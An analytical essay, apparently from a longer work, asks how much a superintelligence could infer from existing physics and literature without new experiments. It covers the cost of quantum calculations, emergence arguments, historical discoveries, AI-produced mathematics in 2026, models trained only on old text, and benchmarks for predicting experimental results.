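The remark that the laws of physics fit on a postcard is roughly true for everyday matter. *The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) describes one equation from quantum mechanics that covers air, water, rocks, fire and people. It has terms for the motion of electrons and nuclei and for the electric forces between them. Its only inputs are the masses and charges of these particles and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Physicists have solved it accurately for single atoms and small molecules, and the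 results agree with experiment in minute detail.

If this equation determines what happens when a chemist mixes two liquids, and she knows what is in the flasks, the experiment only saves her a calculation. How much calculation it saves matters a great deal to a reasoner with limited computing power.

### The cost of 28 electrons

The figure of 10⁸⁴ numbers for one sodium atom bonded to one chlorine atom arises because their 28 electrons don't have separate states. A single function, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all 28 at once. With ten grid points along each of three dimensions, one electron has 10³ = 1,000 possible positions, two have 1,000² arrangements, and 28 have

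1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

Electrons are interchangeable, so a programmer could store each set of positions once instead of once for every way of labelling the electrons. That leaves about 2 × 10⁵⁴ numbers (ignoring spin), still more than ten thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth.

Laughlin and Pines put the practical limit at about ten particles and write that no computer will ever exceed it. This goes too far, because a quantum computer with 280 perfect qubits could hold a state described by 10⁸⁴ numbers, though finding the right state might still be hard.

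Chemists seldom need the whole wavefunction. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of electrons at each point determines everything else about a molecule's lowest-energy state. On the grid above, the density is only 1,000 numbers. But nobody knows the exact formula that turns a density into an energy, so chemists use approximate formulas, some of them fitted to measurements. These are fast, but their accuracy is not guaranteed. Laughlin and Pines complain that such schemes "tend to be the least reliable precisely when reliability is most needed", because nobody has measurements of a new material to check them against.

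A superintelligence might well find better approximations. The 1964 proof implies that an exact formula exists, and physicists have already found some shortcuts. Describing the state of a chain of 100 quantum magnets, each with two states, generally takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, numbers. In 1992 Steven White published a method that finds the lowest energy of such chains almost exactly on an ordinary computer. It works because distant parts of the chain hardly depend on each other.

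However, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient way to evaluate the exact density formula would solve problems that most computer scientists think are too hard even for quantum computers. Their proof, like the theorem of Cubitt and colleagues about recovering equations from data, concerns the worst case. The formula may be much easier to evaluate for the molecules that engineers care about.

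### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson had argued against the postcard argument earlier, in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe".

One of his examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on top of three hydrogens. The laws don't favour either side of the hydrogens, so a state that never changes has to be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse. A real molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride, a heavier molecule of the same shape, doesn't flip at a measurable rate, and sugar molecules never flip. All the sugar that living things make twists the same way. A theorist who started from the laws would find that sugar can twist either way, and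 would need to look at an organism to learn which form it uses. This is a missing fact, so it counts against premise 2 more than premise 3.

Superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, is a better test of premise 3. Anderson points out that physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so. They lacked only the right idea, which a superintelligence might have had much sooner. But physicists were explaining an effect they had known since 1911, and they had hints from experiments. In 1950, for example, they found that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, which suggested that vibrating atoms were involved. Predicting superconductivity without having seen it would have been much harder. Once theorists understood it, they could predict related effects. Brian Josephson predicted in 1962 that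 a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier, and experimenters confirmed it the next year.

Laughlin and Pines make a stronger claim than Anderson. They say that nobody could work out the rules of a system's large-scale behaviour from its equation without doing experiments. Their main evidence is that some measurements on large, messy samples give extremely exact values. For example, experimenters can measure a combination of the electron's charge and Planck's constant very accurately from the electrical resistance of a semiconductor in a strong magnetic field. Laughlin and Pines argue that an approximate calculation can't predict an exact result, so they think nobody can derive such effects from the equation.

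This argument is weaker than it looks, because if a theorist can prove that a quantity must be a whole number, a calculation accurate to 10% is enough to show which one. David Thouless and colleagues gave such an argument for the quantum Hall effect in 1982, for electrons that don't interact, and mathematicians later extended it to many systems in which they do. But all of this work came after experimenters had seen the effect, so it doesn't show that anyone would have looked for the proof without that observation.

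The same exactness can help an engineer. Sound travels through every crystal, whatever its atoms are, and an engineer who knows a crystal's stiffness and density can predict the speed of sound in it without solving the equation for its electrons. A superintelligence that found more rules of this kind would need far less computation for such predictions.

### Processes without shortcuts

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to work through every step, and he calls these processes computationally irreducible. His best-known example, rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white cells. In each new row, a cell is black if exactly one of two things was true in the row above: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The pattern soon looks random, and when Wolfram offered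 prizes for results about it in 2019, nobody knew a quick way to find the colour of the middle cell in the billionth row.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a similar system. The network predicted the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the network was small and couldn't run the rule.

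Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a fast computer can still perform them. Astronomers simulate billions of years of planetary motion in far less time. Irreducibility is also hard to prove. Wolfram bases it on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad conjecture, and as of 2019 nobody had proved that rule 30 has no shortcut. He adds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and that much technology uses them. Engineers can usually choose a design that is easy to predict.

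The argument is strongest for materials, such as salt crystals, that settle into their final state far faster than any computer could calculate it.

### Three kinds of surprise

A discovery can surprise everyone for different reasons, and only some of them leave room for a better reasoner with the same record:

| Why it was a surprise | Example | Could a better reasoner have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
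| Nobody knew the law | Radioactivity, 1896 | No, though it might have noticed that uranium was odd |
| The law was known, but nobody could compute the result | Cuprate superconductors, 1986 | Possibly, with better approximations |
| People overlooked a prediction or a trace | Cosmic microwave background, 1965 | Very probably |

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity while testing a mistaken idea. He thought minerals that glow after exposure to sunlight might also give off X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen had announced a few weeks earlier. He wrapped photographic plates in black paper, put uranium salts on them and left them in the sun, and the plates darkened. When the weather turned cloudy in late February 1896, he put some prepared plates in a drawer. He developed them on 1 March and found strong images, although the uranium had received almost no sunlight.

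In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour. In four days it releases more heat than a gram of coal does when it burns, and it continues for centuries. No law known at the time could explain where the energy came from. To explain it, physicists needed the atomic nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911, and quantum mechanics.

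The record in 1895 contained some hints of radioactivity. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had reported in the late 1850s that uranium salts darkened photographic paper in the dark, but he thought they were releasing stored light. Around 1890 William Hillebrand extracted a gas from uranium minerals and took it for nitrogen. William Ramsay identified the gas as helium in 1895, and physicists later learned that uranium produces it as it decays. A superintelligence that had read these reports could have suggested leaving uranium in a drawer with a photographic plate. It could not have calculated how fast uranium decays, because nobody knew the forces inside the nucleus.

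Because premise 1 is strong for ordinary matter, unknown laws are now less likely to cause surprises in most technology, but surprises from known laws are still common. The cuprate superconductors are the best-known example. By 1986 physicists had a successful theory of superconductivity, in which vibrating atoms bind electrons into pairs. No known material superconducted above 23 K, and many physicists thought the limit was around 30 K. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, then found signs of superconductivity at about 35 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Within a year, groups led by Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu had reached 93 K in a related oxide.

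The equation on the postcard covers these oxides, but electrons in them repel each other so strongly that the usual approximations fail. The simplest approximations predict that pure lanthanum copper oxide is a metal, when it is an insulator. Several states also have almost the same energy, so a small error can favour the wrong one. In 2020 and 2024, two overlapping teams used some of the best available methods on a simplified model of these materials. They found no superconductivity in the basic version, but found it when they let electrons hop slightly further as well. Laughlin and Pines thought it was probably impossible in principle to explain the cuprates from the equation. The later calculations are a reason to doubt that, though physicists still have no agreed theory.

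A 1985 paper by chemists in Caen helped Bednorz and Müller. The chemists reported that an oxide of the same elements conducted like a metal down to −100 °C, but they were interested in other uses and didn't cool it further. Bednorz came across the paper after several years of testing other oxides. A superintelligence might have picked this oxide out of the literature sooner, but someone would still have had to cool it further to test for superconductivity.

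The fractional quantum Hall effect was much easier to compute than the cuprates, though it looks just as hard. When current flows through a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field, a sideways voltage appears. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing discovered that this voltage divided by the current tends to stick at 25,813 ohms divided by a whole number. In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard were hoping to see the electrons freeze into a crystal when they found that the ratio also stuck at three times 25,813 ohms, which is 25,813 ohms divided by one third.

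Robert Laughlin, who later co-wrote *The Theory of Everything*, explained the result in 1983 by guessing the wavefunction. His formula contains a factor (z₁ − z₂)³ for each pair of electrons, where z₁ and z₂ are their positions. The factor shrinks rapidly to zero as the two electrons approach each other, so they stay apart and the energy from their repulsion stays low. The formula implies that the layer can contain disturbances with a third of an electron's charge, and experimenters detected these in 1997.

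A strong magnetic field greatly reduces the number of states electrons can occupy. In a standard version of the problem, six electrons share 16 states, which gives only 8,008 arrangements, compared with 10¹⁸ on the grid used for salt. A computer of 1980 could have handled the smaller number. Physicists did similar calculations soon after the discovery, but had no reason to try them before it. A superintelligence could have run thousands of these small calculations to see what turned up, so the effect is good evidence against the claim about the locked room.

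Theorists predicted part of what happens in twisted bilayer graphene, which is two one-atom-thick sheets of carbon with a slight twist between them. At a twist of 1.05°, the smallest repeating unit of the pattern contains nearly 12,000 atoms. Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald used the speed of electrons in one sheet and the strength with which electrons hop between sheets, both already known fairly well, instead of modeling individual atoms. In 2011 they calculated that near this angle the electrons would slow almost to a stop, so that their repulsion would dominate. The material then has what physicists call flat bands, meaning that the electrons' energy hardly depends on their momentum.

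Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at MIT reported in 2018 that two sheets of graphene, twisted by about 1.1° relative to each other, became superconducting at up to 1.7 K. The group chose that angle based on theory that hadn't predicted superconductivity. A better reasoner might have guessed in 2011, when the theory was published, that superconductivity was likely. Predicting the temperature would have required the kind of calculation that is so difficult for the cuprates.

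The cosmic microwave background is different, because by 1948 the published record contained both a prediction and indirect evidence of it. Andrew McKellar studied starlight that had passed through interstellar gas, and in 1941 he reported that some molecules in the gas behaved as if something were keeping them at 2.3 K. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that radiation left over from a hot early universe should now have a temperature of about 5 K. Nobody connected the two results. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the radiation in 1964 as unexplained noise in a radio antenna at Bell Labs, and in 1965 they published a temperature of 3.5 K, close to the modern value of 2.7 K.

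A superintelligence could have made the connection in 1948. McKellar's result alone wouldn't have been conclusive, since collisions between particles might also have warmed the molecules. But the superintelligence would have known to check whether the temperature was the same in every direction, as it should be if the radiation came from the early universe.

### Mathematics, where deduction needs no data

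Proving a theorem requires no new measurements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

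Mathematicians have checked only part of this. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the computer may have checked the wrong statement. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

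The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One of the most striking results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unverified in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

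A later proof confirmed part of another result, a manuscript's claim that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies this claim. He had developed the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

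These results support premise 3, because an AI seems to have found many consequences of known axioms that experts had missed, and at a modest cost. The support is limited, since the published results cover only about 9% of the problems, and a short proof can exist where a numerical answer would take far too much computing. The results are not evidence for the other premises. Mathematicians choose their axioms, so they don't have to discover which ones nature obeys, and they can prove a theorem without measuring reaction rates or building anything.

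A proof that a physical theory exists mathematically can leave the physical properties it predicts unknown. In later work, OpenAI said its model had proved existence for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, looked through the material, including a version with quarks, and found none of the physics one would want, such as protons or light pions. He also rejects the claim that the work solves half of the official prize problem.

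Some new theorems could make physical calculations faster. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the best possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs about n^2.25 steps, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The schoolbook method needs n³. Making n ten times larger would increase the number of steps 178-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Many approximate methods in chemistry rely on matrix calculations, so a practical version could let them handle larger molecules. But the new method may have overheads that cancel the saving at realistic sizes, and it would not reduce the 10⁸⁴ numbers in the exact wavefunction of salt.

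## AI systems set to rediscover known laws

In a held-back test, researchers give a system only what people knew before some date and check whether it can infer what people found later. They can repeat the test with more data, different data or another system, which they can't do with a historical discovery such as that of Neptune. This makes held-back tests the most direct way to measure how much of a discovery was already in the record.

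The test has two weaknesses. Later knowledge can leak into the system's training data, so that it reproduces the answer instead of deriving it. The tester also knows the answer when choosing the problem and the relevant data, and that choice can give the system a lot of information. For example, if a laboratory could record 1,000 quantities and a law connects four of them, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ ways to pick four, so a tester who provides only the right ones has supplied up to 35 bits.

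### Eureqa

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University reported in *Science* that a program had found laws of physics in recordings of swinging pendulums. The program, which they released as Eureqa, started with random formulas, kept the ones that scored best, and altered and recombined them. They tested it on systems including a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the first and the motion is chaotic. The program took more than thirty hours to find a formula for the double pendulum's energy, but only about eight when Schmidt and Lipson gave it pieces of formulas from simpler systems to start with.

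Yudkowsky judged this "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo", although it could have supported his views on inference. That is harsh, because the program did search an enormous space of formulas. But Schmidt and Lipson had picked a system with few moving parts and supplied the angles and speeds of those parts, with no irrelevant data. The kind of law the program found also depended on what they supplied, since it found conserved energy when given speeds and equations of motion when given accelerations. The scoring rule directed the search toward quantities that stay constant, which physicists had taken a long time to learn were worth looking for.

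### Good predictions, wrong law

A later experiment gave the system much less help. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The data for each system listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, without their masses or the forces on them. The 109-million-parameter network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had never seen.

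Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network relied on anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet from a small set of correct examples. A system that already used Newton's law should have needed very few. The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search for formulas like Eureqa's, to describe the forces it predicted in five different samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsensical. One was

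F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions alone aren't enough to work out the force on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system among the training examples, which is enough in principle to work out that mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The forces this network predicted implied an attraction that fell off exponentially with distance, which is also wrong. So the main finding still holds that a system can predict orbits almost perfectly without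 having found the law behind them.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the correct force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. The models apparently failed to recognise that it applied. Newer models may well do better.

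### A network that sees two positions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the network had failed and found that three changes were enough to fix it.

The first change Liu and colleagues made was to give their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the earlier network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined it, they found that it had learned only a blurry map of space. The second change was to add noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors instead of letting them build up until the planet fell into the sun.

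With these two changes the network predicted well, but it did so as Kepler had, by fitting an ellipse to the 100 positions it could see. The third change was to let it see only the last two. In Newtonian mechanics, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

It takes at least three points to determine an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so a network given only two can't predict the next by continuing the curve. It has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the sun's gravity. Liu and colleagues tested this by using a linear formula to estimate the force from the network's internal activity. The fit was nearly perfect with two positions (R² of about 0.999) and weaker with 100 (about 0.9). For the dimensions of the ellipse, the fit was better with 100 positions than with two.

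The assumption that only the last two positions matter contains a good part of what Newton discovered, even though it doesn't mention gravity, masses or distance. Newton found that a body's current position and velocity, together with the forces on it, determine what it does next. Liu and colleagues knew to use only two positions because they already knew the answer. In an earlier case that Vafa and colleagues cite, a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

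A superintelligence could try every input length from 1 to 100 positions. Specifying one of these lengths takes less than seven bits, but it would need a reason to pick two. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the one given two, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Ranking the networks by accuracy on these orbits would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law. A preference for short explanations might have favoured Newton's law, especially if the data had also included moons, comets and falling objects, which it also covers.

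The experiment was also easier than the original discovery. Every orbit involved one planet and the same sun, and the network never produced an explicit law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force represented inside it only because they knew to look for one.

### Getting a model to forget

Language models are trained on text about nearly every famous discovery, so testers first have to keep them from using the answer. The simplest way is to instruct the model in a prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it has never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly related to the question. A model told that the year is 1911 may still use its knowledge of which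 of that year's puzzles turned out to be important.

Another way is to disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five episodes were historical, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the testers renamed everything. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time under any names because it could recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) from its algebra alone.

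Five episodes and one fairly small model don't prove much about AI in general, but they do show how a tester could mistake memory for insight, and that changing the labels isn't enough to prevent this when the formula itself is famous. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead sets its problems in invented worlds whose laws appear in no textbook. That deals with leakage, but the tester still designs the world and decides what the model sees of it.

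### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter test in a 2025 interview with *Time* and again in early 2026. It would check whether an AI taught only what people knew up to 1911 could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even this cutoff would give the AI part of the answer, because its training data could include Einstein's 1907 work on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

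Several groups have since trained language models entirely on old text. One of these models is GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that 19th-century physics couldn't explain and asked what they implied. He reported that it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration were locally equivalent, he reported, but he considered it too small to reason properly.

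Those answers are less impressive than they sound, because Hla had trained the model to reason about evidence such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. He did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of the model's versions. A person or program with knowledge of modern physics judged which answers were good. The standard version's training text also included some material from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla trained another version without it. He also made *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers Max Planck's early work on quanta but stops just before special relativity.

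Talkie is the largest of these models. *Introducing talkie*, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, describes it as having 13 billion parameters and being trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the release, quotes the questions its makers hope to answer, including Hassabis's question about general relativity. So far they have run easier tests. They measured how much probability the model gave to descriptions of later events, and they tested whether it could write programs after seeing a few examples in Python, a language released some sixty years after the model's newest text. It managed only very simple programs. In one case, it was shown a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

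Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, in *A Language Model from 1913*. They did the most careful work on leakage, removing library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes from their texts. When they trained the model to answer questions, they allowed only answers made of words from a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the", whereas GPT-1900 had learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely. They tested TypewriterLM and other historical models with questions about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, such as the founding of the International Labour Organization, but not about physics. A modern model graded the answers.

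| Model | Text up to | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% | 55.8% | 35.6% |

The figures for earlier events count only answers that also gave the right year. The figures for later events use a looser standard, so they probably include some lucky guesses.

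Some text from after the cutoff dates leaked into the training data, though it seems to have been very little. An earlier version of TypewriterLM explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The current version said that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918, which is the right year but the wrong month. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running publications catalogued only by the year of their first volume, so a journal that began in 1789 had brought in text from after 1964. They also report that Talkie could name the US president of 1936. Talkie's makers had even avoided using modern AI tools to convert scanned pages to text, because such tools can insert present-day facts, as *Time Machine Experiments* notes.

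Low leakage rates are also weaker evidence of clean training data when a model remembers so little. TypewriterLM correctly recalled only about one in sixteen of the events that its own texts could have covered, so this test could easily miss a leaked fact. A test about general relativity also needs a much higher standard than a quiz on political history, because one stray page about curved space could ruin it.

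### Why failure by these models says little

The last two columns of the table give scores on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the hard set. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 52% on the hard set and 77% on the other. Some of the gap comes from the questions' modern wording and topics, but a model that struggles with school science can't be expected to derive the field equations of general relativity.

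GPT-1900's failure is almost no evidence about a superintelligence, because GPT-1900 would almost certainly fail whether or not the texts of 1900 contained everything a superintelligence needed. Success would be much more informative, provided that the tester could rule out leakage and coaching.

There isn't enough old text to fix this by training a much larger model in the usual way. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as Talkie. The old text is also poorly suited to the task. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus, though its library books include some science. All of it is in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from published in German. Running Hassabis's test properly would require a system that reasons as well as today's best models but didn't learn to do so from modern writing, and nobody yet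 knows how to build one.

### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 five researchers proposed a more formal version called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough, without telling the system's developers in advance, and assemble everything known before it. The system could train on this material and consult it during the test. The testers would then describe the problems scientists of the time were stuck on. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

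The proposal warns against giving hints, but its example for special relativity includes one, because it suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's theory predicted time dilation, and nobody measured it until 1938. A physicist in 1904 who was told that moving clocks run slow would have been most of the way to special relativity.

The system could also request experiments. A team acting as its research assistant would supply any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was beyond their techniques, the system could design another approach, which the team would have to carry out. This is a sensible way to test whether an AI can do science, but passing wouldn't show that the published record alone was enough for the discovery. To test that, the committee could run the test both with and without the assistant,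 and count how many experiments the system requested when it had one. The committee could also include some puzzles that led nowhere, because a guarantee that a breakthrough exists would give the system an advantage that Le Verrier didn't have with Uranus or Mercury.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, doubt that AI research is heading towards this kind of discovery. They argue that physics progressed from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to formulas such as Kepler's and then to theories built on principles, such as relativity. In their view, AI has moved in the opposite direction, from programs such as Eureqa, which produced formulas, to the most prominent recent systems, such as DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, which make excellent predictions without any explicit law. They find several cases in which AI solved a problem in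 physics or found a new equation, but none in which it introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework.

Some researchers think AI lacks the judgement to tell which strange idea deserves years of work. They don't blame a lack of creativity, since AI has already surprised mathematicians. Physicists rarely write down how they make that choice, so models have little to learn it from, and training also pushes models towards answers that most people in a field would accept. Zahavy makes a stronger claim, that language models can't invent such ideas at all. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a 1952 letter in which Einstein wrote that no logical path leads from experience to the principles of a theory, only an intuitive jump.

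Some newer evidence fits this account. *EurekaBench* (2026) tested seven AI agents that could run long series of experiments to find the mechanism behind observations. The agents beat human scientists at prediction but did much worse at drawing scientific insights. Still, Shalyt and colleagues admit that the trend they describe reflects what people have chosen to build. Developers who want a better weather forecast, for example, have no reason to ask for a new law as well.

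Shalyt and colleagues also propose testing AI on invented worlds with hidden laws and on Hassabis's 1911 problem. If AI passed these tests but found no comparable theory in the real world, they say, the remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible to test. They could be right, but a simpler explanation would be that, for the tests, someone had already picked a problem with a known solution and collected the right data.

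The missing frameworks may not matter much for most technologies, since the laws governing ordinary matter are already known. Shalyt and colleagues classify Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect as a new solution within existing physics, along with transistors and protein structure predictions. A new drug or molecular machine would also fall into this category.

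## How well the literature predicts new experimental results

If readers could already have worked out an experiment's result from the published literature, they learn nothing new from the experiment. Predicting the results of new experiments is therefore a fairly direct test of how much can be inferred from the literature. Researchers can collect hundreds of ordinary experiments and count how many results a predictor gets right, whereas rediscovery tests, such as asking an AI to derive relativity, cover one famous theory at a time.

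If an experiment has two possible outcomes, and a reader gives probability p to one of them, the result will provide on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A reader with no idea how a yes-or-no experiment will turn out gains one bit of information from the result. A reader who is justifiably 90% sure of the outcome gains 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, the average gain is only 0.08 bits, so the experiment is hardly worth doing.

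In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo's team made an early attempt to test how well language models predict experimental results. For their benchmark, BrainBench, they took abstracts of published neuroscience papers and had an AI change the results but leave the background and methods alone. The predictor had to pick the real abstract from the two, and the team reported that language models beat human experts at this. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy, since even a small model trained for it got over 80% right. The real abstract also includes the result, so the predictor only has to recognise it.

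### Predicting results across the sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Specialists wrote its 405 questions from papers published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, but not what they found. Half the questions are about biology, a quarter are about physics and a quarter are about chemistry, and together they cover 33 sub-fields.

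About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 28% require a number within a range that a specialist considered acceptable. The remaining 32% need a written answer, which an AI graded against a specialist's criteria. The models being tested couldn't search the web, because they might have found the original paper.

The 15 models on the leaderboard for Scale AI's *SciPredict*, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14.7% and 25.3%. Human experts, each answering questions in their own sub-field, scored about 20%. The experts did worst in chemistry, scoring 9%, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. If every multiple-choice question has one right option, someone who guessed randomly on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models.

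Sehwag and colleagues also had the models and the experts rate how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better at predicting their accuracy. But the models did better on questions the experts had rated feasible.

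So some new results follow from established principles, and specialists can tell which ones. The test can't have included many of these. If the experts scored 20% overall and at least 5% in every group, the group in which they scored 80% can't have contained more than about a fifth of the questions.

The models are poor at identifying which of their own predictions are right. This matters for the claim that a superintelligence would need only a few experiments, because skipping most tests requires knowing which predictions are reliable. A superintelligence might well be much better at this than these models, since human experts already are.

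### Which of two AI methods works better

Wen and colleagues studied a narrower question in their own field. They gave a predictor descriptions of two ideas, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers from before June 2024. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than that.

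The trained system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, where a consistent guesser would get 50%. If its predictions were all equally reliable, a researcher who had seen them would still gain 0.78 bits of information, out of a possible 1, by running each comparison. The predictions could help a laboratory decide what to try first, but it would still have to run the experiments.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which probably reflects a little skill, although Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing. They showed the model every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

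Wen and colleagues compared the system with human researchers on 45 harder pairs about language models from the same test set. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best specialist on each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 60%. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and a difference of seven pairs is too small to show much about how far ahead the system is.

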